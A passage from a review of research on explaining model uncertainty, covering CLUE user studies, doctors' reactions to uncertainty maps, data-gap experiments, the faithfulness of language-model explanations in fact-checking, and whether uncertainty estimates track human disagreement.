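Researchers have run a few small user studies to test whether explanations of uncertainty help people, which metrics such as feature flipping do not show. Others have applied these explanations to real data. Most of this evidence concerns specialised methods.

### Predicting when a model will be uncertain

Antorán and colleagues tested whether CLUE helps people predict a model's uncertainty. Their participants were machine-learning graduate students, who stood in for professionals. Each answered 18 questions, half about law students (LSAT) and half about criminal defendants (COMPAS). In each question, participants saw one case that a Bayesian neural network was uncertain about and one that it was certain about. They then predicted whether the network would be certain about a third case.

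In one question, the model was uncertain about a young white man who had reoffended before and had one prior conviction, and certain about a young black man with neither. The third case was a young Hispanic man, also with neither, so participants had to judge whether race or criminal record explained the difference in certainty.

Four groups of ten people saw the same uncertain cases and the same third cases, but each group saw different certain cases. One group's certain cases came from CLUE, another's from a single gradient step, another's from a person who picked similar real cases, and the last group's from a random draw. The table shows how often each group answered correctly.

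| Source of the certain case | All questions | Network certain about the third case | Network uncertain about the third case |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 82% | 71% | 96% |
| Person's choice | 62% | 38% | 93% |
| Random draw | 62% | 31% | 100% |
| Gradient step | 53% | 21% | 93% |

CLUE's advantage came almost entirely from the cases the network was certain about. The percentages imply that ten questions were about these cases and eight were about uncertain ones. People who saw a randomly drawn case answered "uncertain" 149 times out of 180, when the correct number was 80. This was a natural guess, because a volunteer had matched each third case with a similar uncertain one. People who saw CLUE's counterfactuals answered "uncertain" 106 times.

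The CLUE group averaged 3.6 more correct answers per person than the next-best group, a large difference for 18 questions. But the reported p-values overstate the strength of the evidence. The smallest is 2.6 × 10⁻⁹, and a rank test on ten scores per group cannot produce a value that low, so the tests presumably treated each person's answers as independent. Antorán and colleagues acknowledge that their observations may be dependent, but argue that the p-values are low enough for this not to matter.

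An earlier version of the study found a smaller benefit. Antorán and colleagues asked graduate students and members of the public recruited online 24 questions about the same two datasets, showing them four to six labelled examples at a time. With CLUE, accuracy rose from 61% to 67% among students and from 54% to 59% among the public. In some cases accuracy fell, such as from 65% to 50% when students judged epistemic uncertainty in the LSAT data. Each group had only seven to ten people, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The later study's simpler format, with one pair of examples matched to each question, may explain much of its larger effect.

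In a third study, Antorán and colleagues removed sevens with a dash through the stem and fours with a closed top from a training set of handwritten digits, which made the network uncertain about such digits. They then tested two very small groups of students. Five who saw only labelled examples predicted the network's uncertainty correctly 67% of the time, while five who also saw CLUE's counterfactuals were correct 88% of the time.

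Together, these studies suggest that a counterfactual can help people with technical training predict a model's uncertainty about similar cases. They don't show that it helps a judge or an admissions officer make better decisions.

They also provide little evidence about general-purpose methods. The only simpler explanation method in the main study, the gradient step, did worse than a random draw, but it is not model-agnostic. No published study appears to test people on the same task with SHAP scores for a variance or an entropy. SHAP might do worse than CLUE on this task, because a high score for prior convictions does not show how many convictions would make the model certain. An individual conditional expectation curve would show that, and it needs no generative model.

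### What doctors reported

The closest study of an attribution method is in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*. Five medical experts looked at nine images of blood cells, each with a model's classification and an uncertainty score, and said how much they agreed with the classification. They then saw a map of the regions that contributed to the uncertainty and said whether it had changed their confidence.

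Three of the classifications were correct with low uncertainty, three were wrong with high uncertainty, and three were wrong with low uncertainty. Before seeing the maps, the experts agreed with wrong classifications in 12 of 30 responses, so the uncertainty score alone did not prevent overreliance. The maps tended to raise the experts' confidence in the correct classifications and lower it in the wrong ones that had high uncertainty.

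The results were mixed when the model was wrong but had low uncertainty. In four of these 15 responses, the map increased an expert's confidence in the wrong answer. The experts said this was because the map matched their own sources of uncertainty. A sensible-looking explanation can therefore make a wrong prediction more convincing.

The study did not measure whether the experts' diagnoses improved. It also had no comparison group, so simply looking at the image again may have changed some answers. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), in a review of research on explanations in general, notes that people's impressions of an explanation may not match its objective benefit. The study's method is also not general-purpose, because it trains a decoder to reconstruct each input.

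### Whether explanations have improved models

An explanation of uncertainty can suggest what data to collect. To show that this works, a team would have to act on the explanation and measure the result. No application discussed here does both, although one comes close.

Bley and colleagues trained an ensemble of five image networks to classify celebrity photographs as male or female, after removing every training image with eyeglasses. They then fine-tuned a copy of the ensemble on the removed images. Accuracy on a test set of 30,000 photographs rose from 97.9% to 98.2%, or about 90 more correct answers. In a second experiment, with hats instead of eyeglasses, accuracy rose from 98.0% to 98.3%. The test sets include many photographs of people without glasses or hats, so the gain for the affected images may have been larger.

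The researchers applied their covariance method to test images containing the feature missing from the training data, using the 100 whose uncertainty fell most after fine-tuning. The method attributed much of the uncertainty to the glasses or hats before fine-tuning, and a much smaller share afterwards. Because the researchers knew what was missing, this is good evidence that the explanation can locate a gap in the training data.

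However, the explanation did not lead to the improvement. Bley and colleagues had removed the images themselves, so they already knew which ones to restore. They also chose test images that showed a large drop in uncertainty, which favours a clear result. In a stronger experiment, one team would receive an ensemble with an unknown gap in its training data and use the explanations to choose new training images. Another team would choose the same number using only the uncertainty estimates. If the first team's model became more accurate than the second's, the explanations would have been useful.

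The cause was also known in Mougan and Nielsen's house-price test. Their method identified the shifted features that mattered to the model, which could help a team decide which data source to investigate when a deployed model starts to deteriorate. But they did not test whether investigating those features restores a model's accuracy.

The other applications could plausibly help practitioners. For example, a factory could use Mehdiyev and colleagues' explanations of interval width to decide which jobs to allow more time for. Finding out whether this reduces delays would require comparing schedules made with and without the explanations.

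In their electricity-price study, Bley and colleagues suggest that when demand is low and renewable production is high, fossil-fuel plants may sell at a loss to avoid the cost of reducing output. This would make prices harder to predict, and they expect existing forecasting models to become less adequate as renewable production grows. The mechanism is plausible, but they checked it only with a correlation over a single month. A more direct test would be to add fuel prices or the cost of reducing output to the model and measure its errors.

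*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* gives a similar example from lung-cancer screening. The model wrongly predicted cancer in a 71-year-old man, with an uncertainty of 0.92. The yes-or-no feature "smoker" contributed 0.48 of this, more than any other. An oncologist said the feature was insufficient and doctors would need to know how much the man smoked.

That is a useful suggestion, but the score does not establish it. The method multiplies a feature's importance to the prediction by the error in reconstructing its value. Smoking could score highly because the man's other features made it unexpected that he smoked, even if a more detailed measure of smoking would not help. To test the suggestion, the researchers would need to record the number of cigarettes, retrain the model and compare its errors with those of the original.

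### Explanations of a language model's uncertainty

A language model can explain its uncertainty in words, which are easier to read than a list of scores, but the explanation may sound convincing without reflecting what the model computes. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates three qualities, any of which an explanation can have without the others: whether it is faithful, whether people find it understandable, and whether it helps them achieve a goal.

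In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) tested written explanations against the model's uncertainty. Their models took a claim and two pieces of evidence, then classified the evidence as supporting the claim, refuting it or neutral. They estimated uncertainty as the entropy of the probabilities of these three answers.

The method shares the name CLUE with the counterfactual method of Antorán and colleagues but is unrelated to it. It finds related phrases in the claim and the evidence using the model's attention, which measures how strongly the model links different words. Another language model labels each pair of phrases as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. The original model then receives the three most important pairs and writes a verdict and an explanation. A second version also reduces the model's attention to all other words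 while it writes.

The procedure selects phrases by their importance to the answer, not by their effect on the entropy. It could therefore miss a phrase that makes the model less certain without changing its verdict. It also needs access to the model's attention, so it is not model-agnostic.

To test faithfulness, Sun and colleagues inserted a random adjective or adverb into the input, then recorded how much the entropy changed and whether the new explanation mentioned the inserted word. Faithful explanations should mention the word more often when it changes the entropy more, so the two measurements should be positively correlated.

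They ran the test with three open models, of 9 to 14 billion parameters, on two fact-checking datasets. When they simply asked a model to explain its uncertainty, the correlation was negative in all six combinations, from −0.03 to −0.13, meaning the explanations mentioned influential words slightly less often than other words. Supplying the phrase pairs raised the correlation to between 0.01 and 0.09, and steering the attention as well raised it to between 0.02 and 0.10.

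These positive correlations are small, but their size depends partly on how often the explanations mention an inserted word. Suppose the correlation is 0.10. If explanations mention half of the inserted words, the average entropy change is 0.2 standard deviations larger for mentioned words than for the rest. If they mention only 5%, the difference is 0.46 standard deviations. An explanation can also correctly describe a conflict in the evidence without mentioning an irrelevant inserted adjective. The test therefore gives reason to distrust a model's unaided account of its uncertainty, but it cannot precisely measure how faithful the improved explanations are.

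Even with guidance, the models often left out phrases they were given. For the best combination of model and dataset, the explanations covered only 44% of the supplied pairs, and 53% of the pairs in them were not among those supplied.

Sun and colleagues also asked 12 people to rank three explanations, two guided and one unguided, for each of 40 claims. A guided explanation came first for overall quality 68% of the time, close to the 67% expected from random ranking, and for helpfulness 73% of the time. Sun and colleagues report that the guided explanations also ranked higher on average, although agreement between the raters was moderate to low.

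The study compares written explanations only with each other. Sun and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Warren and colleagues in which people judged explanations of uncertainty more helpful than a verdict and a numerical uncertainty alone. That supports offering such explanations, but people can find them helpful without checking facts more accurately.

The method covers only uncertainty that comes from agreement or conflict in the evidence. A model may also be uncertain because the evidence is incomplete or it lacks background knowledge. A model told to discuss conflicts may describe one even when something else is the main cause of its uncertainty.

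### When the uncertainty estimate is poor

Every method in these studies explains an uncertainty estimate, so its usefulness depends on how accurate that estimate is. If a model trained on adults is wrongly certain about a child, a faithful explanation will show which features make it certain, and a doctor might take this as a reason to trust the diagnosis.

CLUE's user studies cannot show whether the network's uncertainty is related to its mistakes. Participants had to predict the uncertainty, so they could have answered every question correctly even if the two were unrelated.

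Researchers can compare uncertainty estimates with several standards, including how much people disagree. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) fine-tuned eight image models and compared each model's uncertainty with the entropy of people's labels, a measure of their disagreement. They used two image collections. CIFAR-10H contains 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles, each labelled by about 50 people. The FER+ test set contains 3,572 faces, each labelled for emotion by up to ten people.

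The rank correlation ranged from 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and from 0.41 to 0.55 on FER+. Averaging the entropies of all eight models raised it only slightly, to 0.36 and 0.57. On half of the CIFAR-10H images, the models all chose the same label although the people did not. Methods that explain only the most uncertain predictions would leave out many of these images. The models' average confidence was above 0.95 on 84% of CIFAR-10H images, and people's disagreement about those images was still three-quarters of the average for the whole set.

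Human disagreement is only one standard, and these results do not show that the models were wrong to be certain. Most of the models misclassified only 8 of the 5,044 CIFAR-10H images on which the models agreed but people did not. CIFAR-10H has about 50 labels per image, and a single careless one counts as disagreement. The result was less reassuring on FER+, where most of the models misclassified 103 of 1,195 such faces.

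The right standard for an uncertainty estimate depends on its purpose. A hospital that wants to send contentious scans to a second doctor needs an estimate that reflects disagreement between doctors, while a developer looking for likely mistakes needs one that reflects the model's errors. Singh and Pakrashi tested confidence, entropy and disagreement between different models, but not Monte Carlo dropout or ensembles of the same network, which may behave differently.

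Uncertainty estimates can also fail to track the model's own errors. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, an ensemble's uncertainty had an average correlation of −0.26 with prediction error on a colorectal-cancer dataset, although this varied considerably between runs. Entropy, a simpler estimate, had a correlation of 0.70 on the same data. Entropy was therefore the better estimate to explain, because even a faithful explanation of the ensemble's uncertainty would have been a poor way to find out why predictions went wrong.

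Before choosing an explanation method, a team can check whether the model makes more errors when its estimated uncertainty is higher. The team can sort labelled cases held out from training by estimated uncertainty and compare the error rates of the most and least uncertain groups. If the rates are about the same, the team needs a better uncertainty estimate before explanations can help it find the model's mistakes.
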